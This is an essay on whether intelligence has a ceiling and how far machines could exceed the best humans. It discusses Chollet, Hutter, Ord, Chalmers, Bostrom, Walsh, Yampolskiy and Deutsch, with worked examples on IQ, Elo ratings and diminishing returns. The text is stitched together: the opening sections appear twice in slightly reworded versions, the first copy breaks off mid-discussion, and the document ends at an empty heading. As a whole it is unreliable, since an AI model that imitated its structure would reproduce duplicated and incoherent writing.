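# Is there a practical ceiling on intelligence, and how far above the best humans is it?

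## What a ceiling on intelligence would mean

A ceiling on intelligence is a level of mental ability that no mind could pass, or that no mind would gain much by passing. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists disagree about where it lies. Some think the most intelligent people in history came close to it, while others think minds far beyond theirs are possible. The dispute bears on what artificial intelligence (AI) might become, though much of the evidence comes from biology, psychology and the history of science.

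Albert Einstein's theories of relativity remade physics, and John von Neumann did original work in mathematics, quantum theory, economics and computer design. Most people could not have done such work however hard they tried. Could another mind be as far above Einstein and von Neumann as they were above an average person? If so, would the difference matter for what it could discover or solve?

Intelligence is often pictured as a line with a mouse near the bottom, then a chimpanzee, an average person, and Einstein. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) recounts an argument about the spacing that he at first found convincing. The argument is that the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial by comparison, so a machine that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might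 go from average person to Einstein in a day. But the picture doesn't establish how far the line extends past Einstein, and calling the second gap "trivial" assumes that distances along the line can be measured.

### Capability and efficiency

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence", which people in this debate use in two senses.

In the first sense, intelligence means capability, or success across many goals. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into one, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes the mathematical version, which averages how well an agent would do in every environment it might face, giving more weight to simpler environments. The resulting score is between zero and one.

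The second sense is efficiency. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it then experiences, into new skills. If two people who know equally little about a game practise it for the same number of hours, the more intelligent one, on this view, is the one who plays better at the end. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system as much skill as she likes with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game with abilities that serve for other things too, but not in a chess program. Efficiency can also be measured by computation, and a system that needs less of it to reach the same skill is more efficient in that respect.

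What a ceiling on intelligence would be depends on whether intelligence means efficiency or capability. Efficiency is a ratio, and a given body of evidence supports only so many conclusions, so we would expect it to have a maximum. Capability can keep rising after efficiency has stopped. If two learners draw equally good lessons from each observation, but one makes a thousand times as many observations, they are equally intelligent in Chollet's sense, though one can do far more. Humans could therefore be near the ceiling on efficiency without being near one on capability. Chollet wrote in 2019 that there was no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. But in March 2026, in posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, he conjectured that smart people are already only a little short of the bound.

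### Theoretical and practical ceilings

Hutter uses noughts and crosses to show what an upper bound on intelligence would mean. A child can learn a strategy for the game in an afternoon, and no genius can improve on it. He contrasts this with chess, which also has a perfect strategy but one that requires far more computation. The player would have to trace every possible line of moves to the end of the game, assume the best reply at each turn, and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. Hutter allows that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but he thinks it probably does not contain enough for a perfect player of the board game Go.

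The theoretical ceiling is the level that no reasoner could pass even with the best possible design and all available resources. The practical ceiling is the level beyond which gains are out of reach with realistic resources, or make no useful difference. The two are the same in noughts and crosses. In chess, the practical ceiling is below perfect play and rises as computers improve. Headroom is the distance between the best that individual people have achieved and the ceiling. It is zero in noughts and crosses and clearly more than zero in chess, where machines have far higher ratings than any person.

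A practical ceiling can come from the task as well as from the mind, because in some tasks more intelligence stops making a useful difference. At noughts and crosses, for example, a player who could look a hundred moves ahead would do no better than one who could look nine ahead, since the game lasts at most nine moves.

In Hutter's theory, the theoretical ceiling on intelligence in general is AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on his measure. No computer can run AIXI, since its decisions are uncomputable, but real systems might get closer and closer to it. No one knows where humans fall on the same scale. Hutter doubts that they are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he cannot rule it out. He also warns that a tiny advantage near the top of the scale might decide a contest between very able agents, much as a split second decides a race.

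### Where growth in ability could stop

Discussions of very intelligent machines often assume that their abilities would stop growing only at the theoretical ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that growth could stop well short of it. His paper concerns AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and he lists six places where that process might level off:

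- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts, would lose some games that start from an unfair position, and could not always predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- Resources run out. Our solar system has one star out of roughly 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow. If a mind that drew on a whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that drew on a single star, the higher level is a very long way off.
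- A type of hardware can reach its best form. An optimal silicon chip may still compute far less, for the same resources, than physics permits.
- A type of algorithm can do the same. An optimal neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, may fall far short of what some other program could do with equal computing power.
- Training data leave things out, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words. Smith's account of the German firm Zeiss supplies an example. Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would stand a millimetre tall. Nobody at the firm could write down how, Smith says, because the method consists of small tricks spread among a great many employees. A system that learned only from documents would miss them.
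- Growth may stall early because of some weakness in the system that starts the process. Elsewhere in the paper Ord considers an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, while the model stays as it was. He expects some improvement and then very little.

Limits on intelligence itself set the theoretical ceiling. Chips, algorithms, data and a poor starting point set practical ceilings, which engineers may be able to raise by changing the design or collecting new data. Resource limits are partly theoretical and partly practical, since no amount of intelligence can add to the number of stars, but a civilisation might take millions of years to use the existing ones.

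None of this determines how far above humans the ceiling is. The best possible silicon chip could be far below the limits of physics and still support a mind far above any person's. A system could also stall at a level that people passed long ago. Nearly everyone agrees that some ceiling exists, but they disagree about how high it is.

Nor is a ceiling easy to detect from below. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off:

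dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is ability, k is the rate at which it would grow if nothing slowed it, and K is the ceiling. The second term is the drag. It reduces growth by 1% when ability is at 1% of the ceiling, by 10% at 10%, and by half at the halfway point. No one would notice a 1% reduction in real measurements, so the early part of the curve looks like unlimited exponential growth. Fast progress in machines, or in the human lineage, is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is very far away.

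### The problem of scale

Measuring how far a ceiling lies above the best humans requires a unit of intelligence, which IQ does not provide. Test designers rank people against other people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. A score of 130 means that a person does better than about 98 people in 100, and a score of 160 puts someone at about one in 30,000. The steps from 100 to 130 and from 130 to 160 are equal because the designers built the scale that way, and no one has shown that they represent equal increases in intelligence. On the same curve, a score of 200 would describe one person in about 76 billion, which is about nine times the number of people alive. An IQ of 10,000 for a future machine is meaningless, because there is no population in which it could hold that rank.

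Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe a further difficulty that machines raise. We may learn something about a person from the puzzles in an IQ test because people who are good at them tend to have other abilities too. A language model can beat the human average on the test without having those other abilities. They also doubt that any better test could produce a single number for general intelligence, because its designer would have to decide how much each kind of task should count, and for every set of weights there is another, about as reasonable, that gives a very different result.

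I think this objection tells against one grand ceiling for intelligence much more than against ceilings on particular tasks.

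## What a ceiling on intelligence would mean

A ceiling on intelligence is a level of mental ability that no mind could pass, or that no mind would gain much by passing. Some computer scientists, philosophers and economists think the most intelligent people in history came close to it, while others think minds far beyond theirs are possible. The answer affects what artificial intelligence (AI) might become, though much of the evidence comes from biology, psychology and the history of science.

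Albert Einstein's theories of relativity remade physics, and John von Neumann did original work in mathematics, quantum theory, economics and computer design. Most people could not have matched either of them with any amount of effort. Could another mind be as far above them as they were above an average person? If so, would it achieve much that they could not?

A popular picture of intelligence is a line with a mouse near the bottom, then a chimpanzee, an average person, and Einstein. In the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander recounts an argument he at first found convincing, that the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial by comparison. If so, a machine that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might get from average person to Einstein in a day. But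 the picture doesn't show how far the line extends past Einstein, and calling a gap "trivial" assumes that distances along the line can be measured.

### Capability and efficiency

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence", which people in this debate use in two senses.

One sense is capability, or success across many goals. Chollet (2019) reports in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized some 70 definitions in a single statement, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Hutter (2012) describes the mathematical version in *Can Intelligence Explode?* It is an average of how well an agent would do in every environment it might face, with more weight on the simpler environments, and it gives a number between zero and one.

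Chollet himself prefers to define intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and what it then experiences, into new skills. If two people who know equally little about a game practise it for the same number of hours, the more intelligent one, on this view, is the one who plays better at the end. Skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce as much of it as she likes with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game with abilities that serve for other things too, but not in a chess program. Someone might also count computation as an input, in which case a system that needs less of it to reach the same skill is more efficient in that respect.

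What a ceiling would be depends on which of the two senses is meant. Efficiency is a ratio, and a given body of evidence supports only so many conclusions, so it is reasonable to expect a maximum. Capability can keep rising after efficiency has stopped. If two learners draw equally good lessons from each observation, but one makes a thousand times as many, that one can do far more even though both are equally efficient. The claim that humans are near the ceiling could therefore be true of efficiency but false of capability. Chollet wrote in 2019 that there was no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. But in March 2026 he conjectured that smart people are already only a little below the bound, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion.

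### Theoretical and practical ceilings

Hutter illustrates an upper bound on intelligence with noughts and crosses, where a child can learn a strategy that never loses and that no one can improve on. He contrasts it with chess, which also has a perfect strategy: trace every possible line of moves to the end of the game, assume the best reply at each turn, and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. The difficulty is the amount of computation this takes. Hutter allows that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but thinks it probably doesn't contain enough for a perfect player of the board game Go.

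The theoretical ceiling is the level that no reasoner could pass even with the best possible design and all available resources. The practical ceiling is the level above which further gains would either require unrealistic resources or make no useful difference. In noughts and crosses, the two are the same. In chess, the practical ceiling is below perfect play and rises as computers improve. Headroom is the distance between the best performance any individual human has achieved and the ceiling. It is zero in noughts and crosses and clearly above zero in chess, where machines have far higher ratings than any person.

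A practical ceiling can come from the task as well as from the mind, because extra ability makes no useful difference at some tasks. A player who could look a hundred moves ahead would gain nothing from it at noughts and crosses, which ends after nine moves at most.

The theoretical ceiling on Hutter's measure of general intelligence is the score of AIXI, an idealised agent. No computer can run AIXI because its decisions are uncomputable, but real systems might get ever closer to it. Where humans fall on this scale is unknown. Hutter doubts that they are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he cannot rule it out. He also warns that a tiny advantage near the top of the scale might decide a contest between very able agents, much as a split second decides a race.

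### Where growth in ability could stop

People who write about very intelligent machines sometimes assume that growth in ability would stop only at the theoretical ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that it could stop well short. His paper concerns AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and he lists six places where that process might level off:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts, would lose some games that start from an unfair position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
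- Resources run out. Our solar system has one star out of roughly 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow. If a mind that drew on a whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that drew on a single star, the higher level is a very long way off.
- A type of hardware can reach its best form. An optimal silicon chip may still compute far less, for the same resources, than physics permits.
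- A type of algorithm can do the same. An optimal neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, may fall far short of what some other program could do with equal computing power.
- Training data leave things out, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words. Noahpinion has a good example in the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would stand a millimetre tall. Nobody at the firm could write down how, because the method consists of small tricks spread among a great many employees. A system that learned only from documents would miss them.
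- Growth may stall early because of some weakness in the system that starts the process. Elsewhere in the paper Ord considers an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, while the model stays as it was. He expects some improvement and then very little.

The limits of intelligence itself set the theoretical ceiling. Chips, algorithms, data and a poor starting point set practical ceilings, which engineers may be able to raise by changing the design or collecting new data. Resources belong partly to each category, because intelligence cannot create more stars, but a civilisation might also take millions of years to reach the existing ones.

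None of this determines how far above humans intelligence could go. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of the limits of physics and still support a mind far above any person's. A system could also stop improving at a level that people passed long ago.

Nor is a ceiling easy to detect from below. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is ability, k is the rate at which it would grow with nothing in the way, and K is the ceiling. The second term is the drag. When ability is at 1% of the ceiling, the drag reduces growth by 1%, which is too little to notice in real measurements. At 10% of the ceiling it reduces growth by 10%, and at the halfway point by half. The early part of the curve therefore looks like unlimited exponential growth, so fast progress does not show that the ceiling is very far away or that there is none.

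### The problem of scale

Measuring how far a ceiling lies above the best humans requires a unit of distance, and IQ does not provide one. Test designers rank people against other people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. A person who scores 130 does better than about 98 people in 100, and about one person in 30,000 scores 160 or higher. The steps from 100 to 130 and from 130 to 160 are equal in points because the designers built the scale that way, but no one has shown that they represent equal increases in intelligence. On the same curve, a score of 200 would describe about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive. An IQ of 10,000 for a future machine would be meaningless, because there is no population in which the machine could hold that rank.

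IQ scores are harder to interpret for machines than for people, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A person's score may indicate more than skill at the test's puzzles because, among people, that skill may go with other abilities. A language model can beat the human average without having those other abilities. They also doubt that any better test could produce a single number for general intelligence. The test's designer has to decide how much each kind of task should count, and for every set of weights there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. This is a serious objection to the idea of a single overall ceiling. It is a weaker objection to ceilings on particular tasks, where the ranking is often clear, and it doesn't apply when one mind beats another at everything, since that mind ranks higher under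 any weights.

Games look more promising, because somebody wins. Chess players use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the gap between two ratings fixes the odds:

odds = 10^(rating gap ÷ 400)

A gap of 400 Elo points gives odds of 10 to the power of 1, so the stronger player should take ten points for every one the weaker player takes. A gap of 800 gives 10 to the power of 2, or 100 to 1, so doubling the gap squares the odds. Ord explains that this is because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them.

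Imagine a chess program that gains 400 points a year.

| Year | Elo rating | Strength (year 0 = 1) | Share of points won against the year-0 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 2,800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The columns all describe the same games, played by a program that improves by the same factor every year. The rating rises in a straight line, the strength grows exponentially, and the share of points flattens out as if the program were running into a ceiling. Hutter similarly transforms a scale on which perfect chess scores 1. If I is a program's score, replacing I with 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and makes the score for perfect play infinite. He finds the original scale more plausible because a small step along it seems like only a small gain in intelligence, but he offers this as an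 intuition, not a proof.

"Ten times smarter" has no fixed meaning for the same reason. It might mean winning ten times for every loss, learning from a tenth of the examples, finishing in a tenth of the time, or solving ten times as many problems. A mind could do any one of these and fail at the rest. Speed is an especially doubtful measure. Hutter asks whether a program that gives exactly the same answers as another, only sooner, is any more intelligent.

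Changing the scale used to measure skill doesn't change which player is better, and no scale can make a player better than perfect. So a ceiling can exist even when the distance to it depends on the scale. Claims about that distance make sense when they specify a task and a unit, such as errors per hundred diagnoses or hours of practice needed to reach a given standard.

### Three questions in one

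The opening question about Einstein and von Neumann mixes three separate questions: how able minds can become, what extra ability would achieve, and what exceptional ability achieved in the past.

A mind could be far more capable than us and still not get much more done, if even a brilliant observer can learn about the world only slowly. The returns to intelligence are how much more a mind gets done for a given increase in ability when its other inputs stay the same. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks both how much more capable than humans AI could become and how easily it could get there. These questions are separate, since AI could progress slowly and still end up far more capable than humans.

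Historians and sociologists have collected evidence on the question about the past. A multiple discovery is one that two or more people make independently, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did with calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton called these discoveries "multiples", and used "singleton" for a discovery by one person or team that has no known independent duplicate.

Both kinds of case help estimate the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a discovery would have come if its discoverer had not made it. A delay of decades suggests that the discoverer had something contemporaries lacked. A delay of a few months suggests that the discoverer was replaceable, though the next person in line might have been just as exceptional.

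## The case that minds can far exceed the best humans

Most versions of this view start from a definition by the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. In a longer extract that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good also thought that someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. His argument doesn't depend on that date, which turned out to be wrong.

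Good assumed that intelligence could exceed that of the best humans. Good (1962) suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby might then cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more. Like the line from mouse to Einstein, this doesn't show how much better than Newton a machine could be.

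### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into premises that an opponent can accept or deny one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. His argument for the step from AI to AI+ is:

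1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will be able to extend that method soon afterwards.
3. Extending the method that produces an AI will yield an AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

Chalmers thinks premises 2 and 3 follow from the definition of an extendible method, so that only premise 1 needs defending. But premise 3 doesn't quite follow, because a method could yield systems somewhat more intelligent than an average person and then run out of improvements well before reaching Einstein's level. The premise holds only if people can keep extending the method across the whole range of human ability.

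### Which methods can people extend?

Humans already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but this method can't be extended in any obvious way to produce greater intelligence, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar problem, because even a perfect copy of an average brain is only as able as the original. Engineers could run the copy on faster hardware, or run many copies at once, but they would still have to discover which changes make it think better.

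Chalmers is more hopeful about programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. Programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can give a learning system a better algorithm or more training. Artificial evolution, which varies a population of programs and keeps the best, can run for more generations. He therefore defends a weaker form of premise 1: either an extendible method will produce AI directly, or a method such as emulation will produce it and then help people find an extendible one.

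The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts this even for machine learning. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he observes that learning algorithms often reach a level on a task that no amount of tuning improves. He adds that getting better at recognising speech does not make a system better at designing learning algorithms. That is a good point about self-improving machines, but Chalmers's premise requires only that people can improve the method. Walsh also attributes the advances of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, largely to bigger data sets and networks, and those are extensions of a method in Chalmers's sense.

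Chalmers does not find it very plausible that humans are already at the top of what is possible, or at a local maximum, where every small change makes a mind worse. Minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible ways to improve them, and a designer can jump to a quite different design without passing through the ones in between.

Even if this is right, AI+ might be only slightly more intelligent than von Neumann. Chalmers gets from there to AI++ with a proportionality thesis, under which increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, on some scale where such percentages are meaningful, 49 generations would produce a hundredfold increase, since 1.1^49 is about 107.

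Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Suppose that better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. Programming ability would then increase with each generation, and other abilities would increase to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers concedes that no one knows how strong that correlation is. A machine could become a superb programmer while its scientific judgement improved only a little.

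### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass humans (summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence need not be faster, but it can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

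Speed and collective superintelligence do not require a new kind of thought. Once a human-level mind runs on a computer, additional computing power can make it faster or run more minds like it. So someone could believe that human reasoning is the best kind possible and still accept that machines will far outperform any individual person.

Speed is generally more useful than numbers. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group needs a task that it can divide, and its members have to spend time communicating. Hutter sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result. One commenter on the reading guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of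 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as much as the number of scientists rose, which would mean that the extra scientists added almost nothing. But the figure for the number of scientists was partly a guess, and others replied that the easier discoveries had already been made.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to define. A person with pen and paper can follow the steps of any computer program, so in principle people can solve any problem a computer can. A discussion question in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* is whether a quality superintelligence would just be a very fast human. In practice, though, an ordinary processor runs a billion steps in about a second, while a person doing one step a second would need almost 32 years and might not understand what the steps meant.

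Speed alone may not make up for a lack of quality in thinking. Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, says that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that no one has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. He also points out that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. This comparison is weak, because someone has to supply the speech-recognition program, and the dog may lack the equivalent. Still, the dog is a poor guide to what a faster human could do, because people can already do science and more speed would let them do more of it.

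### A scientist at 1,000 times the speed

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) includes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A less extreme example is a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than the best living scientist but is otherwise their equal.

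A machine that thought 1,000 times as fast as a human would have the equivalent of 1,000 years to think in one calendar year, and it wouldn't need to sleep. That is 8.76 million hours, or about 110 times the 80,000 hours a scientist works in a 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mind like his at 1,000 times the speed could do the same work in under three days, even if it spent the same share of its time working as he did. It could also learn several neighbouring fields, check every step of its arguments and follow up ideas that a person would abandon for lack of time.

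One mind with 110 careers might achieve less than 110 different people, because it could bring the same habits and blind spots to every problem. It might avoid this by trying different approaches, or it could spend some of its time designing a better mind. Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others.

The machine would still have to wait for the outside world. A bacterial culture that takes 12 hours to grow would take 500 days by the machine's own clock, and a five-year clinical trial would take 5,000 years. Hutter notes that such a mind can think more about its observations but is short of new ones. The full thousandfold gain is therefore most likely in mathematics, where a researcher can make progress by thought alone. Bostrom (2009) writes in *Superintelligence*, an essay that shares its title with the later book, that human brain power is "arguably"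 the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, the gain would be large in many other fields too.

### Are humans the minimum for civilisation?

A machine could outdo people by speed and numbers even if human thinking were already as good as thinking can be, but another argument suggests that better thinking is possible. Our ancestors and their relatives lived for millions of years without farming, writing or cities. Then *Homo sapiens* developed all three within several thousand years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. Humans were apparently the first animals on Earth able to build a civilisation, and the first species to reach a threshold is likely to be only just above it. The first animals to live on land, for example, were probably worse at it than those that came later.

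One argument is that it would be a strange coincidence if the least intelligence needed to build a civilisation were also about the most that any mind can have. Chalmers similarly says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. Hutter knows of no good argument that humans are near the limit even of what biology allows.

The argument is a reply to the claim that humans must be near the ceiling because no other animal comes close to them. But it doesn't show how far above us the ceiling is. If evolution raises intelligence in small steps, the first species to cross the threshold will be just above it, whether the ceiling is slightly higher or a thousand times higher.

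Intelligence also may not have been the last thing humans needed for civilization. On common estimates, *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming only about 12,000. A stable climate, larger populations or accumulated knowledge may have made the difference, in which case humans could have been well above the minimum intelligence long before they built a city. The argument is also about the minimum a whole population needs. Von Neumann was presumably far above that, so some of the room above the minimum is already within the human range and doesn't count as headroom above the best humans.

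### Yudkowsky and Soares's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, say a superintelligence could be "very smart." In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online answer to readers, they calculate that a mind on existing chips could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if each signal from a neuron took 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. Even without any improvement in the quality of its thinking, it could also go without sleep, copy itself and share experiences with the copies.

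The calculation leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron sends a signal. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation this takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence. Their figure is an estimate of how fast a machine could think, assuming someone has found a way to make it think like a person. It doesn't measure how far the quality of its thinking could exceed a human's.

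They add that small intellectual advantages can bring large practical ones, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example of a group that dominated others without having different brains. The example is weak evidence for what a single, more intelligent mind could achieve, because the conquistadors' ships and steel were the work of many people over many generations, and epidemics and local allies also helped them. It does show that a lead in technology can matter a great deal.

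### Can improvement go on for ever and still stop short?

A machine that never stopped improving might still never get past a certain level. Walsh gives the example of a system whose gain in each generation is half the previous gain. If it starts at 1 and its first gain is g, its level approaches:

1 + g(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1 + 2g

Walsh says that such a system would never more than double its intelligence. This is true only if the first gain is no more than half the starting level. If the starting level is 1, a first gain of 0.1 leads to a limit of 1.2, and a first gain of 3 leads to a limit of 7.

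Chalmers considers a similar case, in which a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a compounded total of only about 21%. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind to an intelligence explosion, but suspects that a 10% increase in ability would lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He points out that Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. He calls the difference between them relatively small, though that depends on the scale used to measure it.

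Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that shrinking gains can add up to more than any fixed amount. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, in which every term is smaller than the last. The third and fourth terms sum to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, so the total eventually passes any number.

The table compares three systems that start at 1 and gain 0.1 in the first generation.

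| Later gains | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the current level each time | 2.59 | 13,781 | None |
| Half the previous gain (Walsh) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of the first gain (Yampolskiy) | 1.29 | 1.52 | None |

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but his series grows too slowly to help his argument much. The third system would need 12,367 generations to double its starting level, or about 1,000 years at one generation a month, and about 7 × 10^38 generations to reach ten times that level. Its practical ceiling would therefore be very low, even though it has no theoretical one. A better reply is his other suggestion, that a more able system may make more valuable discoveries about how to improve itself, so its gains need not shrink. Neither he nor Walsh can show from the mathematics which pattern real machines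 would follow.

Walsh's argument is about runaway growth, and he too expects machines to surpass humans, which in 2016 he thought was 30 or 40 years away. The limit in his example is relative to the machine's starting point, so a machine that began at von Neumann's level and improved by 20% would still be more able than any person. Yampolskiy thinks the limits of intelligence may be too far away to matter in practice. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to those limits, or that the limits must be far above us.

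## The case that human thinking is already near the optimum

Some people expect machines to surpass us only in speed and memory, as a new computer surpasses an old one. The physicist David Deutsch argues that no other mind could understand anything that people can't. Chollet argues that smart people already learn almost as efficiently as any mind can. Deutsch's claim is about what a mind can understand given unlimited time, while Chollet's is about how much a mind learns from a given amount of evidence. Neither claim depends on the other, since a mind that could understand everything might still need far more evidence than necessary to learn it.

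### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch relies on an analogy with computers. Early calculating machines each did a narrow range of jobs. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could do the work of any other, given a description of the other machine and enough memory and time. A computer with this property, called universality, can already compute everything that any other computer can. A new laptop is much faster than a home computer from 1985, but with enough storage and time the old machine could compute everything the laptop can.

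Deutsch thinks explanation works the same way. An alphabet can spell words that no one has coined yet, and our numerals can express any whole number. He thinks humans made a similar jump when they became able to create new explanations, and that a mind with this ability, which he calls a "universal explainer", can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. An alien or an AI could be one too, but it would differ from us only in speed and memory, which we could increase with our own computers. Deutsch argues that claiming some things would still be beyond us amounts to claiming that the world is inexplicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

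The comparison seems hasty. Dogs cannot understand prime numbers, even though prime numbers are not supernatural. Deutsch would answer that people are universal explainers and dogs are not, but that is the claim in dispute. Turing could prove his result because he had defined computation precisely, whereas no one has defined explanation well enough to prove anything similar about people. And a person who lacked some concept entirely might not know that anything was missing.

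People also differ a great deal in what they learn, and many never learn calculus. Deutsch can attribute this to a lack of interest or background knowledge. But if some of the difference is due to the ability to understand, that ability comes in degrees, and another mind could have more of it than we do.

### Running a program by hand

The analogy with computers holds only in principle, because running a program by hand is so slow. A language model with seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is small by current standards. It performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations, two per parameter, for every word or piece of a word it produces. A person who did one operation every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 2,200 years to produce one piece and about 220,000 years to produce a paragraph of 100 pieces.

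The person might also not understand the result at all. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Philosophers still argue about whether he succeeded, but few think the man himself comes to understand Chinese. So being able to carry out any program doesn't show that we can understand whatever a mind running that program would understand.

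Deutsch could reply that an explanation is usually much shorter than the computation behind it. That is often true, but one mathematical proof may be an exception. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy a² + b² = c². This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, which would take a person reading 25 characters a second about 250,000 years to read. Mathematicians understand the question, the method and the reasons to trust the computer, but no one has a short explanation of why the limit is 7,825. Perhaps someone will find one. If there isn't one, a mind that could take in the whole proof would know something about it that we don't, even if its only advantage over us were memory.

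Universality therefore concerns the theoretical ceiling on what minds can understand. Even if Deutsch is right that humans share this ceiling with every other mind, a speed superintelligence could work out in a year what would take humans longer than our species will last.

### Chollet's ratio

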